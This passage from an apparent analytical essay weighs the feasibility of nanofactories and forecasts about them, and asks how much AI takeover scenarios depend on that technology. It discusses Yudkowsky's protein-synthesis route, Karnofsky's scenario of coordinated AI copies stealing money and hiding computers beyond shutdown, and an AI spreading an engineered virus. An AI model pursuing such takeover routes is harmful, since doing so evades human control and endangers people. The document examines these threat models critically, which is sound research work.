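Garfinkel's best-known example is from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, the economist who admires *Nanosystems* but expects APM to take centuries. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that rewrites its own code and soon takes over the world. Hanson asked whether he really expected the economy to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right "unless you're talking about the tail end after the AI gets nanotechnology". He suggested that it would take some years to bring the AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six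 orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology and further after that. The figure of twenty was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky accepted it only for the last stage. Garfinkel gives this exchange in a footnote and says the prediction would still be extreme at ten orders of magnitude with a delay.

Growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week takes about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. In Drexler's calculations, production systems double in just under three hours. Growth at roughly the faster rate therefore follows from accepting *Nanosystems* and assuming that no resource runs out. But some resource would run out, because a single kilogram of machinery that grew by twenty orders of magnitude would weigh about 20 times as much as the Earth's atmosphere.

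Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. According to the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson said that writers on nanotechnology had once speculated about a sharp threshold, with no nanobots one day and lots of cheap ones soon after. He thought opinion had since moved against this idea, because larger-scale manufacturing would make more economic sense.

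An audience member asked how any AI could take over quickly when mines and tank factories take so long to build. Yudkowsky answered with a story about two aliens watching the first humans. One alien says intelligence won't help these creatures, because their brains can't control their ribosomes, so they can't grow new limbs or spit venom. But humans built factories, and did so far faster than evolution had produced ribosomes. Yudkowsky's point was that an AI might likewise build its own infrastructure instead of waiting for ours. As an example, he suggested that an AI able to solve protein folding could email a DNA sequence to a company and receive the proteins within 72 hours.

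The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI must always work through existing factories. But it's a poor guide to how quickly an AI could build its own, because humans took hundreds of thousands of years to build theirs, which is fast only compared with evolution.

### How much does a bad forecast count?

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because so many people respect Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky often draws attention to his successes. He later said he had read through old papers and mailing lists and used the examples that first came to mind. He also said that he had drawn a conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky, and that he should have either argued for it properly or dropped it.

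A list chosen this way can show that someone has made serious mistakes, but not how often. The five worst of 100 forecasts would look much the same whether the other 95 were good or bad.

Garfinkel conceded that it might be unfair to hold Yudkowsky to something he wrote when he was about 20. He still counted it, because few people of that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about ten years and then found an organisation to prevent it. The old belief also closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI. One commenter instead thought better of a young person who acts on an alarming belief than of one who holds it and does nothing.

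Another commenter had a stronger objection to Garfinkel's claim that Yudkowsky made overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. The two clearest failures, from 1999 and 2001, both come from the very beginning. The 2001 prediction was that his team's AI would probably surpass humans around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel listed the 2008 debate under "somewhat disputable examples". Yudkowsky has also disowned everything he wrote before 2003, although Garfinkel says he admitted to a different mistake, underestimating how hard it would be to make an AI safe.

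Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, defended Yudkowsky for a different reason. He said that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thinks the main reason to defer to anyone on large questions is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that copying their exact probabilities matters much less.

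Garfinkel replied that someone can have original ideas without having reliable probabilities, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true, and may be too attached to it. Ngo's defence is a good reason to read Yudkowsky on nanotechnology, but only a weak reason to share his confidence. The failed forecast counts mainly against his sense of how soon things will happen, and is not evidence about whether a workable nanofactory design exists.

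### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Titotal began his 2023 review of the diamond experiments by looking up the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". He found no matches in Google Scholar and very few in an ordinary search, all of them by Yudkowsky or traceable to him. The earliest was a tweet from September 2021. Titotal guessed that Yudkowsky had coined the phrase to make nanobots seem more vivid.

He thought this was unwise because the words sound like an established scientific term. Readers may assume that specialists have studied such things, and if they look them up and find nothing, they may conclude that the writer made it all up. The phrase had already put people off. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, the movement that funds much AI-safety work, cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, gave it as an example of future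 technology that feels unreal but may still arrive.

Yudkowsky broadly accepted a suggestion that stiff diamond-like parts weren't essential, and said he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria. He said the word "diamondoid" made people panic because nobody knew how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. Titotal thought the new name was "significantly worse", because it describes real bacteria equally well and anyone who searches for it will find ordinary biochemistry.

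He's right about the wording. The change also made the claim harder to test. Chemists can study a machine made of diamond and perhaps rule it out, whereas "covalently bonded" covers a huge range of materials. Yudkowsky may well intend that breadth, since he doesn't care which material works. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested saying "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". Titotal said he would vastly prefer that, because it would describe the belief accurately without borrowing scientific terms.

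### From "if" to "will"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more general complaint in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of writing on the ethics of nanotechnology. He argued that authors first suppose that a technology is possible, then discuss its consequences as if it were already on the way. For example, a writer might say that if machines could copy themselves outdoors they could destroy all life, so governments must decide now how to stop them. The decision is urgent only if such machines are reasonably likely, but the writer has said only that they're conceivable. Nordmann also thought that ethical attention is scarce, and that remote possibilities divert it from existing technologies.

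Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that people can't decide which problems deserve attention first until they know what they value, and that thinking about imaginary cases helps them learn this. Her argument is a better reply to the charge of wasted attention than to the charge of bad logic. A writer can study an unlikely case and keep saying how unlikely it is.

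*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a good test case for Nordmann's charge. *Resources for Chapter 6*, a page on the book's website, lists "impossible sci-fi technology" among the objections the book itself answers.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a longer page in the same online supplement, starts with the molecular machines inside living cells and then turns to algae, solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide whose population can double in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares call living things an existence proof that extraordinary machines are possible for anyone clever enough to use ribosomes in new ways or build better ones. They add that biology sets only a lower bound on what is possible, and that a much smarter mind "may" find it relatively easy to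 improve on.

Nordmann's criticism mostly doesn't apply to this passage. Yudkowsky and Soares write that physical possibility "is no proof that engineers will be able to do it", and they treat the time needed to develop the technology as a separate question. Critics accuse AI-risk writers of ignoring this distinction.

They then try to close the gap with a historical example. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books, about 10¹⁵ bits, would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a modern two-terabyte memory card, whose storage element they say is about 0.6 millimetres on each side. The card holds one fifty-seventh as many bits, and they credit Feynman with coming within three orders of magnitude. But by their own figures, the storage element also has roughly 110 times the volume of Feynman's cube,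 so its density is about 6,000 times lower, or nearly four orders of magnitude.

Feynman's prediction about storing information was still impressive, though forecasters have done unusually well in that field. In the same lecture, he proposed manufacturing with mechanical hands that would build smaller hands, which would build smaller ones still, until an operator had many tiny factories. Nobody has built that, and chip-makers reached small scales by a completely different method. Someone using the lecture to judge what superhuman engineers could do should count both the prediction and the manufacturing proposal.

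Other parts of the site are less conditional. The book's extinction story ends with an AI that repurposes stars and boils the oceans to cool its machines. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the particular technologies are "all speculative, in a sense". They consider it an "easier call" that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits, and say that it doesn't matter how close. This is much like Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, and it's reasonable for a chapter set after the AI has won, when it has as much time as it likes. But before the AI has won, people might stop it, so it isn't enough that it would reach those limits eventually. The earlier chapters therefore need a separate argument about speed. The supplement's argument is that such an AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than people and would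 not lose much time to experiments. Kokotajlo and titotal's disagreement was about how much time experiments would take.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say in *Resources for Part II* that the book's extinction story "isn't a prediction" and warn readers not to get too attached to one narrative. That is good advice, but a reader who follows it can't use the story as evidence for how quickly things would happen.

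Critics of the book have mostly focused on this question of speed. 80,000 Hours lists several of their responses on *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, its page for a video about the book. In one, a short review, the philosopher Will MacAskill, who co-wrote one of the accounts in which nanotechnology comes after robot factories, complains that the book relies on an unstated assumption that AI progress will suddenly jump. In another, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that the book's claims are hard to test before it is too late. Neither criticism depends on whether a nanofactory is possible.

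### Is biology any easier?

The AI in the book's story first spreads an engineered virus that gives people cancer, and develops molecular machines later. A reader who has doubts about nanotechnology therefore has to consider the biology too.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks AI-risk writers and their allies have also exaggerated the risk that engineered diseases could end humanity. He makes this case in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series on his blog Reflective Altruism. One estimate he disputes is Toby Ord's, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over the next century. Thorstad doesn't deny that a terrible pandemic is possible, but he argues that extinction is far harder to cause and that the published evidence doesn't support estimates anywhere near that high.

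A disease that infected 99% of the world's people and killed 99% of those would still leave about 160 million alive. To cause extinction, it would have to reach remote islands and ships at sea, and get past the quarantines people would impose as soon as they understood the danger. Few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone, and those that came closest to wanting it had little success with biological weapons.

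Writers on the subject often say they can't publish their best evidence because it might help terrorists. The precaution is sensible, but Thorstad points out that it leaves everyone else unable to check the claim. He thinks people who make extraordinary claims still have to support them. The researchers who warned about mirror bacteria did a good deal to meet that standard by publishing some 300 pages of technical argument that other biologists could criticise.

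A defender of the AI scenario can answer part of this. A hostile AI might have the motive that human groups lack, and it could release several diseases at once or hunt down survivors by other means. It also wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control, since 160 million scattered and frightened people might be unable to resist. So Thorstad's argument is much stronger against extinction by disease than against a takeover that uses disease. But the defender is assuming that an AI could design a virus far worse than any known one and get it right with little testing, which is another feasibility claim that needs its own evidence.

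### Does the argument need nanotechnology?

Some people who worry about AI would rather leave nanotechnology out of their arguments. Someone who worked in materials science wrote a post called *For FAI* (FAI means "friendly AI") on the website LessWrong in about 2013, asking whether nanotechnology was "putting our best foot forward". The writer considered programmable self-copying machines less likely than human-level AI. Adding them to a story about AI makes the story sound more plausible but can only make it less probable, because both things have to be true. The story also loses credibility with physicists, who are likely to class it with the theories of "people on the internet who have their own ideas about physics". The writer was already convinced that a smarter-than-human AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents.

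One commenter replied that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen powerful technologies an AI might invent, so the chance that at least one would work was pretty high. If each of 12 routes has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 72%. But the routes may all depend on fast experiments, which would make having many of them less helpful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that laboratory work can't be rushed, in which case all 12 fail, and that otherwise each has an independent 20% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 47%.

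Yudkowsky's defence, that nanotechnology is only a lower bound, fails if nobody can build the machines. Defenders sometimes reply that existing weapons would be enough, because an AI could seize nuclear arsenals or modify a virus. If so, those weapons set the lower bound and nanotechnology is only an illustration. This is a legitimate answer, but anyone who gives it should name the method that replaces nanotechnology and defend it. Otherwise the critic can refute one technology after another without ever addressing the underlying argument.

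The defence also applies only to Yudkowsky's use of nanotechnology as a threat. His example of a rescue, destroying the world's AI chips, relies on nanomachines too. A hostile AI might manage with bombs and viruses, but those are much less useful to someone who wants to stop every dangerous project without killing anyone. If nanomachines are infeasible, the danger may shrink a little, but that rescue would be impossible and Yudkowsky would have to find another task powerful enough to replace it.

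In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky set aside superintelligence and new technology and asked what AIs with roughly human abilities could do in large numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky estimated that they could run several hundred million for about a year.

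The estimate divides the computing used for training by the computing needed to run each copy. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, the same amount of computing could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The result depends heavily on both figures. If each copy needs ten times as much computing, the number of copies falls to 32 million.

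Karnofsky supposes that these AIs want to take over and can coordinate. They could earn money, steal it or persuade people to help them. With the money they could buy their own computers and keep them somewhere people couldn't easily shut down, then build robots and weapons. Each step resembles something people already do. None requires new chemistry, so the objections to nanofactories don't apply.

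Karnofsky's argument does need the AIs to cooperate, which titotal doubted in his exchange with Kokotajlo. If the AIs had different goals, some might gain by exposing the others. Copies of a single model might be more likely to share a goal, but nobody can yet be sure of that. His argument therefore has weak points too, but they concern AI behaviour and computer security, which researchers can study today.

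The claim that AI could take over doesn't depend on fast new technology, but the claim that it would do so suddenly and without warning depends on it much more. According to Garfinkel, early presentations of AI risk often began by arguing for a very fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and built the rest of their case on that. Without self-copying machines, an AI has to acquire computers, factories, robots and human helpers, which take months or years to assemble and are hard to hide. Even the development of nanotechnology might be visible. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, Ben Snodin expects a long period of development with clear warning signs before advanced nanotechnology arrives.

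It also becomes less likely that everyone would die at the same moment. An AI that runs on ordinary computers needs power stations, chip factories, mines and people to repair them. If it killed those people before it had robots to replace them, its machines would soon stop. It would have a good reason to wait, which would give people more time to notice and respond.

A slow build-up gives people plenty of evidence that AI is becoming powerful, but much less about what it intends. Companies would build most of the same data centres and robot factories for ordinary profit, and these facilities would look no different if the AI running them intended to use them for something else. A takeover could still come as a surprise after years of growth that everybody saw, just as a military coup can surprise a country that has known the size of its army for decades.

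## What probabilities have forecasters and funders given?

Published estimates of the chance that nanotechnology will kill everyone, or nearly everyone, by 2100 range from 0.01% to 5%. These estimates are based on different methods and often address different questions.

### The 2008 survey

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute were informally surveyed for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers. For weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, these were 25% for at least a million deaths, 10% for at least a billion, and 5% for human extinction. The median for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was also 5%, the joint highest of any cause listed. It was 0.5% for extinction caused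 by a nanotechnology accident and 19% for extinction from any cause.

The sample was poor. People who travel to a conference about catastrophes probably worry about them more than other experts do. Nanotechnology was also among the conference's topics, according to Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), so some participants may have answered soon after hearing about its dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people responded, and they advise readers to treat the results cautiously. They also left out blank answers. Some people may have left a blank because they thought the chance was zero, and excluding them would raise the median.

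The answers also seem inconsistent. The median chance of extinction was 4% for all wars but 5% for nanotechnology weapons alone. If the same people had answered both questions and had assumed that such weapons would be used in wars, the figure for wars couldn't have been lower. Some may have been thinking of terrorists using them, but it's at least as likely that many guessed quickly without comparing their answers.

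### What Open Philanthropy did with its review

Open Philanthropy's 2015 review of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) gave no percentages and found no consensus on feasibility. Two of its five interviewees, Drexler and Phoenix, said that a form of APM able to pose serious risks or change society significantly might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three, Moriarty, Jones and Marblestone, thought it was further off. Eleven years later no such technology exists, but the forecast remains untested because the investment and agreement it depended on did not happen.

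The interviewees agreed that a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless someone ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That gave a funder a good reason to wait. Open Philanthropy considered funding policy research, the technology itself, or meetings to settle whether APM was feasible. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, but Open Philanthropy didn't know whether faster progress would be good.

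Open Philanthropy gave other risks priority over atomically precise manufacturing (APM). In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) named biosecurity, research on geoengineering and possibly AI as the leading candidates, before anyone there had looked into nanotechnology. By the end of 2015, Open Philanthropy had hired someone to work full-time on biosecurity and had put significant time into a $1.2 million grant on risks from advanced AI. Its ranking of causes that year put APM on the fourth of five levels and marked it "not prioritized".

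Open Philanthropy informally rated the overall risk from APM as medium. It ranked APM low largely because nobody had suggested a strong way to spend money on reducing that risk, so the ranking was not a judgment on whether APM could work. Climate change was on the same fourth level, despite its medium-high risk rating, because other funders were already spending heavily on it. The review was also quick. GiveWell says its staff typically spend a fixed amount of time on these overviews instead of continuing until they have answered every question.

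### Snodin's estimates

In 2022, Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant PhD, published probability estimates for atomically precise manufacturing (APM) after the equivalent of about nine months' full-time work. He first split APM into versions of increasing difficulty.

He uses "complex APM" to mean roughly what Drexler proposed: very stiff machinery that works in a vacuum, performs many operations a second and feeds parts to larger assembly systems. Consequential APM must also make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery must produce a kilogram of products within three days. Advanced nanotechnology is anything with roughly those abilities, whether or not it works as Drexler imagined.

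| Claim | Snodin's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Complex APM is feasible | 50% |
| Consequential APM is feasible | 5–25% |
| Advanced nanotechnology of some kind is feasible | 20–70% |
| It arrives by 2040, before transformative AI | 1–2% |
| It arrives by 2040, after transformative AI | 3% |
| It arrives by 2040 by either route | 4–5% |

Snodin knew of no convincing argument that complex APM was impossible, but he wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that no suitable arrangement of atoms exists. He gave consequential APM a lower probability because a machine that works might still be unreliable or too expensive to maintain. He based his dates mostly on slow progress. He guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years, and he saw little commercial reward for the next few steps. His median date for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible, is about 2110.

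The 3% comes from multiplying three guesses. Snodin gave a 16% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2040. He gave a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible. If both were true, he gave a 40% chance that someone would develop it between the arrival of the AI and 2040:

0.16 × 0.50 × 0.40 ≈ 0.03

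He invited readers to substitute their own numbers. Someone who gives transformative AI a 60% chance by 2040 and keeps the other two figures gets 12%. The 40% should probably rise too, because AI that arrives earlier has more time to work before 2040. A reader's views about AI can therefore raise the estimate several times without any new evidence about chemistry.

Snodin describes his figures as "very made up and not stable". One commenter found even 4–5% astonishingly high, arguing that no existing research programme would lead to advanced nanotechnology by 2040. Snodin thought that if the technology turned out to be much easier than it looked, the most likely reason would be unexpectedly fast progress with scanning probe microscopes, although he didn't consider that approach the most promising. He knew of the project in Ottawa, whose recent results are a small surprise of the kind he described.

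### Possible, by when, and how deadly?

On the prediction website Metaculus, *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* gave a 24% chance by 2030, 56% by 2040 and 77% by 2050, as of December 2024. Only 19 people had made forecasts. Proving a technology feasible is easier than building it, so these figures could be right even if nobody has a nanofactory in 2050.

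The play-money prediction market Manifold had a question that used Snodin's definition, *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* In April 2025 traders put the chance at 45%, although Snodin had given at most a 25% chance that anyone could ever build such a system. The traders may have expected much more from AI than Snodin did. Their estimate doesn't deserve much weight, though, because few people bet on the question, and someone who thought the price was wrong would have had to wait up to 15 years to win play money. A matching question, *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, stood at 13% in May 2026, and that price doesn't deserve much weight either.

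Forecasts of catastrophe are much lower. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters estimate how likely each cause would be if a global catastrophe happened by 2100. The series defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years. In November 2025 forecasters gave nanotechnology 2% and AI 28%. The nanotechnology question had 183 forecasters. A smaller group of 83 gave a 48% chance that a nanotechnology catastrophe, if one happened, would reduce the population by 95% or more. If we assume a 15% chance of any global catastrophe, these figures imply about a 0.14% chance that nanotechnology nearly wipes out humanity. In September 2023, a Metaculus forecast that gave more weight to people with good track records put that chance at 0.01%. Some of the difference may come from changes of opinion between the two dates, but the method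 of averaging can easily shift a figure this small tenfold.

A probability of catastrophe combines several judgements, which can hide large disagreements:

P(catastrophe) = P(feasible) × P(built by the date, if feasible) × P(catastrophe, if built)

Suppose Ann gives these an 80%, 50% and 2% chance, while Bob gives them 10%, 20% and 40%. Both get an overall probability of 0.8%. If an experiment then proved APM feasible, Ann's estimate would rise to 1% and Bob's to 8%. Kokotajlo and titotal agreed closely on whether something like a nanofactory is possible and much less on when it might appear, but neither answer shows how likely they think it is to kill anyone.

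It's also unclear whether a forecaster should count Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI builds nanomachines and uses them to kill everyone, under AI or nanotechnology. Many would presumably put it under AI. The 2% for nanotechnology is therefore weak evidence against his scenario, and the 28% for AI is weak evidence for the part of it that involves nanomachines.

### Experts and superforecasters

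The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could bring people's estimates of existential risks closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and the rest superforecasters. They wrote out their reasons, argued with each other and could earn money for persuading others. The main risks they considered were AI, nuclear weapons and disease, so the tournament is relevant here mostly as a test of the method.

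According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

Four months of discussion hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the lack of change would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the long term, and overestimated how worried the others were.

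Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. They recalled trying to argue with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates through written comments, and waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore better evidence that this format didn't persuade people than that the disagreement can't be resolved.

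About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts weren't a neutral panel either. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but even a small fraction of the effect seen in the public survey would matter for a figure like 1%.

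### AI and biological risk

In its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to suppose that AI had matched the best of several teams of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

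Those are one-year risks, so they are lower than they would be over the longer periods the other forecasts cover. If the risk stayed the same every year, 0.3% a year would add up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% to about 14%. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is also a far smaller disaster than the ones in the tournament.

Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that score until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

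Experts do not seem to have raised their estimates to 1.5% a year after o3 passed the test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the respondents and the exact definition of an outbreak were different, but a fivefold increase should have been visible. People may react more strongly to a capability when they imagine it than after it has arrived and nothing terrible has happened. The answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

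The same 77 people predicted the results of the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI models. They expected 27% of the AI group to finish the main tasks, and 5.2% did. That group also had 77 people, so the shortfall is far too large to be due to chance. They predicted 12% for the group with only the internet, and the result was 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters came closest, with predictions of 16% and 8%. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with predictions of 40% and 30%. After seeing the results, the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

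AI did well on a written test sooner than forecasters in this field expected, but then helped beginners with laboratory work less than they expected. One test and one trial can't establish a general rule, but the second error matters as much as the first when using AI's test scores to predict how quickly it could build new technology.

### Which forecasts have come due?

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be scored by September 2025. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. Both groups expected faster progress in physical technology than occurred. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while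 the median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. The scores so far therefore give no reason to prefer the experts' 6% chance of extinction to the superforecasters' 1%, or the reverse.

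The institute has since set up a larger panel of experts and superforecasters, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its second survey covered AI in scientific discovery. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports some of the results. The experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems (a set of mathematical problems worth $1 million each) by 2030, and a 60% chance that it would do so by 2040. 23% of the experts expected AI to solve FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems, by 2030.

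When surveyed in April and May 2026, the panel's members expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The forecasts about mathematics are a poor guide to APM, though, because proving a theorem doesn't require building new laboratory equipment.

Forecasts are also easy to misread. One question asked the panel's members to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported their answers as if they were probabilities that the progress would happen. Titotal explained the mistake in detail, and the institute revised *Introducing LEAP*.

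None of the nanotechnology forecasts has reached its date yet. The earliest are for 2030, and their results will be weak evidence of which forecasters were more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of proof of feasibility by then at 24%, as Metaculus did, and another puts it at 1%. If no proof appears, the first will have given that outcome a 76% chance and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by only about 1.3 to 1.

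## How should physical arguments and track records be combined?

Nobody will be able to score most of those forecasts for years, so anyone who needs a probability now has to estimate it from physical arguments and the record so far. A physical argument may contain a mistake, and a record of failure may reflect a lack of effort. Simple arithmetic can allow for both problems, though the answer often depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

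### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a physicist argues that a machine can't work and puts its chance of success at one in a thousand. That is the chance of success if the argument is sound, and the argument may not be. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. They apply it to catastrophes, but it works for any event. If X means that the machine succeeds and A means that the argument is sound, then:

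P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Say a reader is 80% sure the argument is sound, and would give the machine a 30% chance if it isn't. The total is:

0.001 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0008 + 0.06 ≈ 0.061

That is about 6%, some 60 times the physicist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. If the physicist had said the machine was impossible, the total would still be about 6%. If the reader's doubt about the argument fell from 30% to 10%, the total would fall to about 2%. So it's more useful to look for flaws in the argument, and to ask what would follow from one, than to refine the physicist's number.

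Very small probabilities deserve the most suspicion. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an unnoticed mistake in any human argument is far larger.

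Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, but his theory was missing radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the right theory, but their model left out reactions of one form of lithium, so the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation mistake, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

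Drexler's safety margins protect him against only some of these mistakes. If he designs an arm to be ten times stiffer than it needs to be, he can get the stiffness wrong by a factor of three and the arm will still be stiff enough. But no margin on stiffness helps if the molecule at the tip reacts in a way he didn't think of.

Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. One safety study of an American accelerator took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. As Ord and colleagues point out, even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance that the argument fails, which is over a million times the calculated risk. A case for nanofactories also has many steps. If it had 30, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all were right would be 74%.

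The same formula applies to optimistic arguments. Suppose an engineer argues that the machine has a 99% chance of success, and the reader is again 80% sure that the argument is sound and would otherwise give the machine a 30% chance. The reader's estimate should then be 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 85%. In both cases, doubt about the argument moves the estimate towards what the reader would believe without it. But no reader can be 80% sure of both arguments, because they contradict each other and at most one can be sound.

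Finding a flaw in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Five years after the American accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious gap in the case for its safety. When they repaired the argument, they estimated an even lower risk. Likewise, a critic who finds a mistake in *Nanosystems* hasn't shown that nanofactories are infeasible.

A second argument helps if it could be right even when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of showing that the machine can't work, both would fail only 4% of the time, and the 6% above would fall to about 1.3%. Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" arguments are less independent than they look, because both assume that a machine must grip individual atoms. Drexler's reply that it doesn't have to therefore weakened both.

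### Turning a record of failure into a number

In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a run of successes or failures into a probability. Assume that a technology has the same unknown chance p of arriving in any year, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives:

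∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of m more failures after n have already happened, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is whatever remains:

m/(n + m + 1)

*Engines of Creation* came out in 1986, and 40 years later Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) still called Drexler's dream "far from reality". After n = 40 years without success, the chance of success within m = 10 more years is 10/51, or about 20%.

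Now suppose AI packs 400 years' worth of earlier effort into the next decade. Then m = 400, and the chance is 400/441, or about 91%.

Both figures assume that the technology is feasible. Suppose instead that at the start it had a 50% chance of being impossible, in the sense that no amount of effort would ever produce it. Forty failures are certain if it's impossible, but have only a 1/41 chance if it isn't. The chance that it is possible after all is now:

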